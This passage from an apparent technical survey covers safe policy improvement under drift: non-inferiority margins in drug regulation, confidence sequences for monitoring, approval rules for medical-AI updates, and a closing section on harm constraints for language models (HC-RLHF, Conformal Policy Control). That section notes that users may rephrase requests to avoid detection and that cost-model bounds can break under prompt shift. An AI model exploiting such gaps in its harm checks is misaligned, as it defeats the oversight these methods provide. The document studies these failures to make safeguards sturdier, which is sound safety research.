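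Hu and colleagues prove that, over $T$ rounds, DUET's expected total loss exceeds the baseline's by an amount that grows only in proportion to $\log T$. For an ordinary learning algorithm in a changing environment, the excess can grow in proportion to $\sqrt T$. When $T$ is a million, $\log T$ is about 14 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

The guarantee requires the baseline to give every item some positive probability, so that playing it also supplies data on the alternatives. Hu and colleagues show that without this condition, keeping so close to the baseline can force an algorithm to fall behind the best fixed choice by a total that grows at least in proportion to $T/\log T$, much faster than $\sqrt T$. The guarantee also holds only on average, so it is weaker than a 95% guarantee for a single run. It sets no minimum level of performance, so an algorithm that follows the clinic's baseline from 0.50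 down to 0.35 still satisfies it.

Other methods start from a required minimum level of performance. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) says that small or zero violation is difficult or impossible to guarantee without knowing how the environment will change, and assumes a known limit on the total change. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) guarantees zero violation even when that limit is unknown. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because these methods add up violations over many episodes, so good episodes can offset bad ones.

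### Baselines that nobody can run again

So far, the baseline has been a policy one could still run, but often the old policy is no longer available. The hotel's old policy averaged 0.50 in its first log by showing both offers. If the hotel's partner withdraws B, every visitor sees A, which has a click rate of 1/3, and the average falls to 0.33. Beating 0.50 is then no longer the same as beating the policy the hotel can actually run.

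In medicine, the baseline is usually whatever doctors were doing, and doctors change their practice. Suppose they gave a high dose to 80% of patients in the first half of a log and, after a new guideline, to 20% in the second half. An analyst who estimates their policy from the whole log gets 50%, which doesn't match what they did in either half.

Even without such a change, estimating the baseline from the log weakens the guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves that methods such as SPIBB still work when they replace the true baseline with action frequencies from the log, but with a higher error probability and extra slack that depends on the number of trajectories. The proof accounts for random error in the frequencies and assumes that the recorded state contains the information the baseline policy used to choose actions.

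Doctors often know things about their patients that are not in the record. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) gives this as a reason why real clinicians may get better results than a learned policy with a higher estimated value. Its model of the clinicians picks treatments at random, with the frequencies observed in each state. Suppose half of the patients show a sign at the bedside that nobody records, and a drug is the right treatment only for them. Patients do well 80% of the time with the right treatment and 20% of the time with the wrong one. Doctors who see the sign get good outcomes 80% of the time. A policy that copies their frequencies gives the drug to a random half of the patients and gets good outcomes 50% of the time. When SPIBB copies an estimated baseline in states with little data, it likewise reproduces the doctors'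 treatment frequencies without the unrecorded information they used to choose treatments.

A baseline that learned as it ran is also hard to reproduce, because its average reward can vary between runs. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) considers health apps whose users respond well at first and then lose interest. It proves, for a simple environment with two decision times, that the average reward under two common learning algorithms doesn't settle on a single value, however many people take part. Another run of the same trial could end with a clearly different average, so a past score from such a system describes only the run that produced it.

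If nobody can run the baseline, the clinic can't test whether a candidate is better than the baseline would be now. It can choose a new reference that it can measure now, such as current practice, or keep the baseline's old score and argue that it still applies.

### How drug regulators judge an old reference

Drug regulators have dealt with that argument for decades. If an effective treatment for a serious disease already exists, giving some patients a placebo would be unethical, so trials compare a new drug with the established one, called the active control. These non-inferiority trials are designed to show that the new drug is not worse than the control by more than a set margin.

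The trial measures the two drugs side by side, so it supplies an up-to-date comparison with the baseline. It lacks the floor, which here is the result with no treatment. If $T$, $C$ and $P$ are the results with the new drug, the control and a placebo, then

$$T-P=(C-P)-(C-T)$$

The new trial estimates only the last term, $C-T$. The control's advantage over placebo, $C-P$, comes from earlier trials and is assumed to be about the same now. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this the constancy assumption in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). If it is false, two drugs can look equally good because neither works, which is another form of the clinic's first case.

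The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the control's whole assumed effect, and ruling out a loss larger than M1 shows that the new drug has some effect. M2, usually smaller, is the largest loss that doctors would accept. Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, cut deaths by 2.6 per 100 patients in earlier trials, with a 95% lower bound of 2.1. The FDA took 2.1 as M1 and half of it, 1.05, as M2. A trial of a newer drug, reteplase, ruled out an increase of 1.05 deaths per 100 patients over streptokinase, and the FDA approved reteplase.

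The smaller margin also protects against some loss of constancy. Streptokinase's benefit could fall by 60% from the original estimate, to 1.05 deaths prevented per 100 patients, and a drug that passes would still be better than no treatment. If the benefit had fallen to 0.8, a drug that led to 1.0 more deaths per 100 patients than streptokinase could pass in a large enough trial, even though more patients would die on it than on a placebo.

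#### Six trials of warfarin

The FDA's guidance also uses warfarin as an example. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Six placebo-controlled trials, published between 1989 and 1993, provided the past evidence for a later trial of a new drug. The table gives strokes and other clots per 100 patient-years.

| Trial | Warfarin | Placebo | Difference | Relative reduction |
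|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFASAK | 2.18 | 5.28 | 3.1 | 59% |
| BAATAF | 0.62 | 2.99 | 2.4 | 79% |
| EAFT | 4.14 | 13.3 | 9.2 | 69% |
| CAFA | 2.95 | 4.56 | 1.6 | 35% |
| SPAF I | 3.08 | 8.20 | 5.1 | 62% |
| SPINAF | 1.84 | 4.97 | 3.1 | 63% |

The event rate among patients taking warfarin varied almost sevenfold across the six trials, so a past rate for warfarin alone would be a poor reference. The rate was highest in EAFT, even though warfarin prevented the most events there, because that trial enrolled only patients who had recently had a stroke or transient ischemic attack. The relative reduction in events compared with the control group varied less, from 59% to 79% in five of the trials. The exception, CAFA, stopped early and recorded only 18 events.

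The FDA notes that in non-inferiority trials, relative effects tend to carry over to new populations better than absolute ones. Whether a margin is safe can depend on which of the two is assumed to stay constant. If a drug prevents 60% of events, it prevents 3 per 100 patients when the untreated rate is 5, but only 1.2 when better general care has lowered that rate to 2. A margin of 1.5, half of the old benefit, could then let through a drug that is worse than no treatment. A hotel can check in its logs whether the difference or the ratio between two offers' click rates has been steadier from season to season.

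A ratio that was steady across old trials may no longer hold. The FDA asks whether other medicines, the mix of patients or doctors' skill at keeping blood clotting within the target range have changed since the warfarin trials. Because warfarin's results depend on that skill, "give warfarin" doesn't fully specify the baseline. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) adds to this list changes in how doctors diagnose the disease and in the dose of the control drug. ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs, repeatedly reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the standard treatment of the time. Standard treatment now includes two more kinds of drug, and the FDA says nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors still provide that benefit when added to them.

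#### What regulators ask for

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) recommends adding a placebo group, where that is ethical, to check constancy directly. If the control beats placebo by about as much as before, constancy is credible. Without a placebo group, the company has to compare the new trial with the old ones on the control's results, the patients' characteristics, departures from the protocol and missing data. The agency warns that the margin may no longer be appropriate if the control performs differently from what the company assumed.

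The agency also expects a new drug to keep a set fraction of the control's effect, as a safeguard against changes too small to detect. In its example, the 95% interval for the control's past advantage is 10 to 16, and a margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of the lower value. That 60% also depends on constancy. If the control's advantage today is only 6, a drug that passes may keep as little as 2, or a third of that advantage.

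Neither regulator has a formula for how much to tighten the margin. The FDA calls the choice "inevitably a matter of judgment." When medical practice has changed too much, it advises using a different design, such as adding either the new drug or a placebo to each patient's current treatment.

### When a baseline stays valid

A clinic or a hotel can apply the same reasoning to its own baseline.

| Condition | What can establish it |
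|---|---|
| All the baseline's actions are still available, and its action probabilities are on record | Logs and current records |
| Its performance was steady throughout the log | Logs, up to the date they end |
| Today's patients or visitors resemble those in the log | Logs and the features of new arrivals |
| The baseline is above the floor now | Running the baseline now |
| The candidate is no worse than the baseline now | Running both at once, with random assignment |
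| The floor is at the right level | Judgment |
| The allowance for further change is large enough | Judgment, informed by past changes |

The checks on logs are easy to run because evaluating a baseline on a log it produced requires no importance weights. They can rule a baseline out, but, like any stationarity test, they can't show that it still works.

The clinic can answer that question by running the baseline, but this takes many patients. If the baseline's true score is 0.50, the clinic needs about 620 patients for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is above 0.45. To detect that a candidate at 0.55 is worse than a baseline at 0.60, it needs about 1,200 patients under each policy. Random assignment matters because comparing this month's candidate with last month's baseline would mix the difference between the policies with any change in the patients. If the running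 policy gives some probability to every action that the baseline would take, importance weighting can replace a separate baseline group. That doesn't work when the baseline is doctors who act on unrecorded signs, so they would have to treat some of the patients themselves.

If the baseline may already be below the floor, assigning patients to it is hard to defend, for the same reason that regulators rule out placebos in serious disease. The clinic then has to test the candidate against the floor alone.

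Someone still has to set the floor and decide how long a comparison stays valid. Suppose the clinic is confident that its candidate outperforms the baseline by at least 0.03, and its doctors judge that this margin could shrink by at most 0.01 a month. The result then supports running the candidate for three months. The 0.03 comes from the data, but the 0.01 is the doctors' estimate of how fast their patients and practice can change.

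## How can drift be noticed after deployment, and can updates continue safely?

The clinic's three-month limit depends on its doctors' estimate of how fast their patients and practice can change. The clinic can check that estimate by watching results as they arrive. It will want to check often, but ordinary confidence intervals don't account for repeated checks.

### Intervals that stay valid however often one looks

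An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at a single sample size, fixed in advance. If the clinic recalculates the interval after each of ten equal batches of patients, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is 19%, even if nothing has changed. With 100 batches, it is 37%. A clinic that drops its policy the first time an interval looks bad will often be reacting to chance variation.

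A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $[L_t,U_t]$, one for each sample size $t$, that are all correct together with the stated probability:

$$\Pr\big(L_t\le\theta\le U_t\ \text{for every }t\big)\ge1-\delta$$

Here $\theta$ is the true value. The clinic can check the interval after every patient and stop whenever it likes, and the chance that any interval it has seen excludes $\theta$ is still at most $\delta$.

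Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, explain how this is possible by imagining a gambler. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that a policy's value is $v$. After $t$ visits, the gambler's wealth is

$$K_t(v)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i\,(w_ir_i-v)\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the importance weight, $r_i$ the reward and $\lambda_i$ the stake, which the gambler picks before visit $i$. If the value really is $v$, each factor averages 1 and the game is fair. A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever multiplying one's money by 20 in a fair game without debts to 1 in 20. The 95% confidence sequence therefore keeps every $v$ against which the gambler has never reached 20 units.

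Suppose the claim is that a policy earns 0.5 clicks per visit, its weights are all 1, and the stake is 0.5. A click then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.25, and a visit without a click multiplies it by 0.75. If the true rate is 0.7, wealth grows by about 7% per visit and typically reaches 20 after 43 visits. The intervals remain valid even if the stakes are poorly chosen, though they are wider.

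Karampatziakis and colleagues use this for what they call gated deployment. The old policy keeps running while the hotel calculates a confidence sequence for how much better the candidate is. The candidate takes over if and when the lower limit rises above zero. In a 2021 test on images of handwritten digits, where the candidate was better by about 0.17, the method needed 657 records at 99% confidence. A live trial of both policies needed 440, or 220 for each. The live trial was faster, but if the candidate had been worse, 220 users would have received it, compared with none under gated deployment.

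### Following a policy through drift

The gambler's argument assumes that the policy has one fixed value. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, drop that assumption. They estimate the policy's average value so far:

$$\bar\rho_t(\pi)=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\rho_i(\pi)$$

Here $\rho_i(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on visit $i$, given the visitors up to that point. It may change in any way from visit to visit.

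The method works because the error in a weighted reward, $w_ir_i-\rho_i(\pi)$, has an expected value of zero on every visit, whatever the value of $\rho_i(\pi)$. The errors therefore have no trend even when the environment does, and one can bound how far their sum is likely to move from zero. The width of the interval is proportional to $\sqrt{V_t\log\log V_t}/t$, where $V_t$ measures the accumulated variation in the weighted rewards. If the variation per visit stays steady, the width shrinks only slightly more slowly than the usual $1/\sqrt t$.

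The assumptions are mild compared with those of earlier methods. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the usual conditions for importance weighting apply. The log must record exact action probabilities, and the running policy must give some chance to every action that $\pi$ might take. The running policy may be learning as it collects data. The mix of visitors and their responses may depend on who visited earlier, but not on the hotel's earlier offers or people's responses to them. If the hotel's offers altered its later visitors, the interval would no longer describe what would have happened under $\pi$ from the start.

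Suppose the hotel now runs its candidate, which shows offers A and B equally often, and wants to estimate how the old policy, which showed A three times in four, would have performed. It gives visits with A a weight of 1.5 and visits with B a weight of 0.5. A's click rate is 40% throughout, while B's is 60% for the first 5,000 visits and 20% for the next 5,000. The old policy would have averaged 0.45 clicks per visit in the first half and 0.35 in the second, or 0.40 overall. A typical 95% interval after 10,000 visits runs from about 0.37 to 0.43. It is two to three times as wide as an ordinary interval because it has to stay valid however often the hotel checks it.

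In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the value changed abruptly at visit 1,000. After that, the gambler's intervals failed to contain the average, while the new intervals still contained it.

### Why a running average hides a recent fall

The interval from 0.37 to 0.43 correctly covers the old policy's running average, 0.40, but not its current value, 0.35. The candidate's value has fallen from 0.50 to 0.30, which is even lower, but its running average is also 0.40.

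Suppose the hotel's floor is 0.45. If the candidate averages 0.50 over 5,000 visits and then drops to 0.30, its overall average takes another 1,667 visits to fall to the floor. After 50,000 visits at 0.50, it takes 16,667. The longer a policy has done well, the longer its average stays above the floor after a collapse, and the upper limit of the interval crosses the floor even later. The average difference between two policies also lags. If the candidate beats the baseline by 0.05 for twenty weeks and then trails it by 0.05, the average difference stays positive for another twenty weeks.

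One remedy is to start a new test every week. A gambler can bet against the claim that the candidate's value has been at least 0.45 on every visit this week. The bet stays valid under drift because changes in the value above 0.45 only make the bet less favorable to the gambler. If the true value is 0.30, a well-chosen stake grows to 20 units after about 64 visits.

However, 52 weekly tests, each with a 5% error rate, could produce two or three false alarms a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%. The gambler then has to reach 1,000 units, which takes about 146 visits. At 1,000 visits a week, the hotel would still notice the fall within days of the next restart.

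Detecting a smaller fall requires a longer window. If the candidate drops only to 0.42, the same test needs about 3,800 visits, so a weekly test will usually end before it can raise an alarm. The hotel could run both weekly and quarterly tests and divide the permitted error between them. These figures assume the stakes are set for the actual size of the fall. If that size has to be estimated during the test, more visits will be needed.

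### Keeping a small share for the baseline

A fall below the floor shows that something is wrong, but not whether the baseline policy would be doing better. To find out, the hotel can permanently assign a random share of visitors to the baseline, so that both policies are compared in the same season and against the same competitors.

Let $q$ be the baseline's share and $d$ the amount by which the candidate has become worse than the baseline. With click rates near 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting the drop at 95% confidence takes roughly

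$$n\approx\frac{6.2\times0.25}{d^2\,q\,(1-q)}$$

visits in total. The table converts this to weeks for a site with 1,000 visits a week.

| Share left to the baseline | Candidate worse by 0.05 | Worse by 0.10 | Worse by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62 weeks | 16 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| 5% | 13 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 0.8 weeks |
| 10% | 6.9 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 0.4 weeks |
| 50% | 2.5 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 0.2 weeks |

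These delays assume a single test that uses only data from after the drop. Continuous monitoring takes longer, perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as long, and late outcomes add further delay.

Raising the share from 1% to 10% makes detection nine times as fast, while raising it from 10% to 50% makes it less than three times as fast. A larger share also means giving up more clicks while the candidate is better. If the candidate is normally better by 0.05, the hotel gives up 260 clicks a year with a 10% share and 26 with a 1% share. But if the candidate becomes worse by 0.10, the hotel loses about 155 clicks before detecting the drop with a 10% share, and about 1,550 with a 1% share. The 10% share therefore gives more clicks overall if such a drop happens at least once every six years or so.

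#### When the baseline needs no visitors of its own

If the candidate chooses at random among the same actions as the baseline, importance weighting can compare the two policies without a separate group. After the spa weekend lost its appeal, the candidate earned 0.25 per visit and the old policy would have earned 0.29. To detect the difference, the hotel would need about 8,100 visits if it gave the old policy a 10% share, but about 220 if it reweighted the candidate's own log, because every visit provides information about one of the two offers. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show how to build a confidence sequence for the difference directly, which avoids the waste of combining two separate intervals.

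The hotel would still need a real baseline group if its candidate policy always took the same action in a given situation. A clinic would also need one if its baseline were doctors acting on signs that aren't recorded.

### What to do after an alarm

The usual response is to revert to the old policy, which helps only if the old policy is still acceptable. Operators can use the live comparison and the floor together to decide what to do.

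| Candidate now | Baseline now | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Above the floor, worse than the baseline | Above the floor | Revert, then retest the candidate |
| Below the floor | Above the floor | Revert at once |
| Below the floor | Below the floor | Stop using both |
| Above the floor | Below the floor | Keep the candidate and end the baseline's share |

Stopping both policies requires a fallback, such as manual dosing at the clinic. The clinic has to prepare it before the alarm, because arranging for extra doctors takes longer than reverting to the earlier policy.

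A clinic without a live baseline group can't tell the second row from the third. It knows that the candidate's performance has fallen, but its evidence about the baseline predates the change that caused the fall. In an emergency it may have to revert to the baseline anyway, and it should then immediately test whether the baseline meets the floor.

After reverting, the clinic can retest the candidate by gated deployment. The test should leave out records from before the change and the records that set off the alarm. The records that set off the alarm exaggerate the fall, because an alarm is more likely when results are unusually bad by chance.

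### How ten acceptable updates can add up to a bad one

Reverting deals with a policy that has gone bad. Most organizations also want to keep improving their policies, and they must choose a reference for each update. Suppose a clinic accepts an update if it is at most 0.02 worse than the current version, perhaps because the new version is cheaper or simpler, and each update loses 0.01.

| Update | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
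|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

All ten approvals are correct by the clinic's rule, but together they worsen the outcome for 100 in every 1,000 patients. If every update lost the full margin, the score would end at 0.60. Larger samples don't help, because no test made an error. Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the gradual loss of quality when each approved version becomes the reference for the next. Comparing every update with the original version would have stopped the decline at the third update, where the total loss reaches 0.03.

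Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several approval rules for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update had to be better on one measure and at most 0.05 worse on the other. In the first simulation, each proposed version was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Every proposal met the rule, but any two in a row made both measures worse. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen steps, then alternately declined and improved for ten steps at a time.

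| Reference for each update | Final specificity, steady decline | Final specificity, improvement and decline |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Latest approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Original version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Every version approved so far | 0.781 | 0.799 |

Sensitivity followed almost the same pattern. Comparing with the latest version gave the worst result in the first simulation and the best in the second. Comparing with the original prevented bio-creep but let later versions lose much of what earlier ones had gained. Only the rule in the last row did well in both simulations.

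That rule, aACP-BAC, counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. It tests each proposal against the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 steps to below 0.2. This limit slows down good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, specificity over the whole period averaged 0.753 under this rule, 0.770 when the latest version was the reference, and 0.790 when everything was approved.

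#### Why this control needs unchanging data

The tests use data collected before an approval to judge how versions will compare after it. Feng and colleagues found that the error control held when all versions got better or worse together, because their ranking stayed the same, but failed when the ranking changed. In that simulation, the proposals were worse on average but looked better at certain times, which is when the rule approved some of them. Specificity ended at 0.632, compared with 0.772 for software that never changed.

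Even defining an error is hard in this setting, because an approval that looks bad this month may look good the next. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using their rules. They also suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Approving updates while the data change

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, observes that locking the software isn't safe either, because a locked model can still get worse. The proposed method, learning-to-approve (L2A), allows the environment to change, even in response to the software, as long as no version's average error rises above its recent level by more than a known limit.

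To give L2A an alternative when every version is bad, the software may decline to predict and refer the patient to a doctor. Each referral adds a fixed penalty $c$, measured on the same scale as prediction errors.

1. It runs several approval strategies in parallel. One always refers patients to a doctor, one approves nearly every update immediately, and others fall in between.
2. After each batch of results, it multiplies each strategy's weight by $e^{-\lambda\times\text{loss}}$, where $\lambda$ is a learning rate, and rescales the weights to add up to one.
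3. It combines the strategies' choices according to their weights.

With $\lambda=1.6$, about the value in Feng's simulations, a strategy that loses 0.1 per step gains weight relative to one that loses 0.3. After ten steps, the ratio of the first strategy's weight to the second's has grown by a factor of $e^{3.2}$, or about 25.

Feng proves that the expected average loss stays below $c$ plus a chosen margin, however poor the proposed updates are. The simulations used a margin of $0.6c$, so the guaranteed bound on the expected average loss was $1.6c$. The known limit on change makes the method practical by allowing a larger learning rate. In one of Feng's examples, the standard theory, which doesn't use this limit, would require a learning rate about a third as large to guarantee the same loss, and good updates would take effect much more slowly.

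The 2020 experiments included predicting which patients would die in hospital, using intensive care records from 2009 to 2019. The loss of a locked model rose from 0.08 to 0.10, the latter equal to the loss assigned to a referral. Approving every quarterly update gave an average loss of 0.075, and L2A came close with about 0.08. The drift was slow, partly because the hospital had shifted the dates to protect patients' privacy, so approving every update happened to work. The drift was clearer in restaurant and shop reviews, where the task was to predict star ratings. A locked model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars, and L2A did almost as well as the best strategy.

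L2A requires doctors to handle the referrals, somebody to supply the limit on change, and correct outcomes for a representative sample of patients at every step. Its guarantee covers only the average over the whole period.

Both studies concern prediction software. Developers can run every version, released or not, on the same patients and compare its predictions with what happened. A dosing policy is harder to update because each patient receives only one dose, so every comparison needs importance weights or random assignment.

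*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) addresses that problem for a system that keeps trying new treatments. The system is allowed to do worse than standard care by more than a set tolerance in only a small share of cases, such as 10%. When a patient receives another treatment, their outcome under standard care can't be observed, so the method uses past patients' records to estimate an upper limit on it. After an abrupt change in the patient mix, the method pauses and reweights those records. Under gradual drift, it gives older records less weight and assigns every second decision to standard care to keep the comparison up to date.

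In simulations, correct reweighting kept violations below the 10% limit after an abrupt change. But half of all decisions is a lot to give up, and the method covers only context shift. Under concept drift, old records can cause errors until enough new ones arrive.

### Current rules for medical AI

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed letting a company release updates without seeking approval again if it had already described its planned changes and its procedure for testing them, and if the updates followed that procedure. Feng and colleagues wrote their paper partly because the proposal contained no specific design for such a procedure.

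The current US rules are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A company submits the plan with its application to sell a medical device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the company can then make the covered changes without a new application, though some other changes still require one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) says these plans are particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

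Fixing the test in advance prevents a company from choosing a lenient one after seeing the results, but it doesn't determine which version each update should be compared with. If a plan allowed small losses and required comparison only with the previous version, a company could follow it exactly and still produce the ten-step decline above.

Other countries may adopt similar plans. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalized a document on how regulators can adopt them and what a plan should contain, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Regulation of devices based on generative AI is less settled. That same month the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. In October US and UK officials were still developing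 their frameworks, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

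## Do safety guarantees for language models survive changes in use?

A language model fits the framework of safe policy improvement fairly well. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the model gives a probability to every possible response. Developers usually start from a model that already follows instructions and train it further, so the starting model is the reference policy. A context shift is a change in what people ask, and concept drift is a change in how good or harmful a given response is, for example because regulators have withdrawn the drug it recommends.

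In one respect, language models are easier to test than dosing policies, because a developer can give last week's prompts to a new model and read its responses. If people or another model can judge those responses, the developer doesn't need importance weights, which can be extreme. For example, if a new model makes each word of a 200-word response 2% more likely, the weight of that response is $1.02^{200}$, or about 52.

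### Testing a newly trained model for harm

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the split-and-test procedure to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people prefer. The preference data contain pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, one label marks the more helpful response and a separate label marks the more harmful one.

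1. Train a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the harmfulness labels. A higher cost means a more harmful response.
2. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Use the training set to train a candidate that earns a high reward, stays close to the reference model and keeps a pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit $\tau$.
4. Score the candidate's responses to the held-out prompts with the cost model, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost.

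This bound uses Student's t-distribution, as the 2015 procedure does. The candidate passes if the bound is at most $\tau$; otherwise, the method returns "No Solution Found". The estimate in step 3 adds a larger margin than the bound in step 4 to allow for overfitting to the training prompts.

Because the limit is fixed, a candidate can pass even if it is more harmful than the reference model. If the candidate fails, the developer may go back to the reference model, but the procedure does not show that that model meets the limit.

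The 2025 experiments used three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. Chittepu and colleagues first trained them on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. The preference labels came from the dataset used for Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average cost without a confidence test. To check the guarantee, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model with a permitted error rate of 10%. All 30 candidates passed, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. This is barely enough evidence for the guarantee, because a method with a true error rate of 9.5% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 30 runs without a failure.

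HC-RLHF met all five limits tested on 4,000 held-out prompts, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each result comes from a single run. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, a difference of borderline statistical significance. HC-RLHF's lead in helpfulness was clearer, at 55 to 30.

#### Which prompts and which harm?

The bound covers the average cost that one learned cost model gives to responses, for prompts that follow the same distribution as the held-out set. Suppose a candidate's responses to ordinary requests have a cost of −2, and its responses to requests for dangerous help have a cost of 8. If a tenth of the held-out prompts are dangerous, the average is −1.0. With 4,000 prompts and a 10% permitted chance of error, the upper bound is −0.94, so the candidate passes if the limit is zero. If dangerous requests later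 make up more than a fifth of prompts, the average rises above zero, although the candidate hasn't changed.

Chittepu and colleagues say their guarantee assumes a stationary prompt distribution. They warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. A developer could repeat step 4 every month on new prompts without new human labels, because the cost model does the scoring. This would reveal a context shift if the cost model scores the new prompts correctly, but not a change in what people consider harmful, because the cost model learned from old judgments.

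The limit itself is also hard to interpret. The cost model's training loss for a pair of responses is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y^+)-C(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the more harmful response to prompt $x$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two costs matters. One could add 5 to every cost, or a different amount for each prompt, without changing the loss, but the average cost would move relative to the limit. Safe RLHF adds a term that pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. HC-RLHF leaves that term out, so a cost of zero doesn't mark a boundary that people drew. When the mix of prompts changes, the average cost can therefore move for reasons unrelated to harm.

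Adding the term may not be enough. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) points out that five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A harmless response can then get an unsafe score because the others were even safer. In one of the paper's examples, Safe RLHF's cost model gave a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe, to a response that told a novelist to call a locksmith. The paper proposes training the cost model on the labels alone. This gives the limit a clearer meaning, but the labels still reflect people's judgments at the time they wrote them.

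### Capping how far a new model can move

HC-RLHF accepts or rejects a finished model. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead limit how much of the new model's behavior reaches users. They start with a safe policy whose rate of violations, such as false medical claims, is at most a tolerance $\alpha$. They then cap the ratio between the new policy's probability of each response and the safe policy's:

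$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(y\mid x)\}}{\psi(x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the cap, and dividing by $\psi(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a medical question has three possible responses, and only the speculative one contains a false claim.

| Response | Safe policy | New policy | Ratio | Result with a cap of 2 | Result with a cap of 1 |
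|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 20% | 0.29 | 29% | 40% |
| Detailed | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | 57% | 50% |
| Speculative | 5% | 40% | 8 | 14% | 10% |

The method chooses the cap by starting near zero, where the result is the safe policy, and trying increasing values. For each cap, it estimates the violation rate under that cap by reweighting the violations in the safe policy's log, then adds an allowance for the worst possible next response. It stops at the last cap whose estimate is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10% and a large log, the cap in this example would be 1.

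Rejection sampling then enforces the cap without retraining. The system drafts a response with the safe policy and keeps it with probability $\min\{\text{ratio},\beta\}/\beta$; otherwise, it discards the draft and tries again. With a cap of 1, it always keeps detailed and speculative drafts but keeps cautious ones only 29% of the time. Overall, it keeps half the drafts, so a response takes two drafts on average.

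The guarantee limits the expected violation rate to $\alpha$ plus a term that grows with how much a single record can change the cap. This limit holds on average over possible logs, so an individual log can still produce a cap that is too high.

#### What the cap is worth after a change

Prinster and colleagues assume a stationary environment, in which the change of policy is the only difference between past and future data. They say that the method may need recalibration if the mix of prompts shifts.

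If regulators withdraw the drug that the detailed response recommends, the safe policy's violation rate rises from 5% to 30%, and the capped policy's rises from 10% to 60%. The cap stays at 1 because the old log records detailed responses as correct. Going back to the safe policy would halve the violation rate to 30%, still three times the tolerance.

The cap still has some value, because the formula implies that the capped policy is never more than $\beta/\psi(x)$ times as likely as the safe policy to give any particular response. For any prompt, its violation rate is then at most $\beta/\psi(x)$ times the safe policy's current rate, however the environment has changed. In the example this factor is $1/0.5=2$, which matches the ratio of the two policies' violation rates before and after the withdrawal. A developer who keeps checking the safe policy can use the factor to limit the harm from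 the capped policy, though it may be too large to help for long responses.

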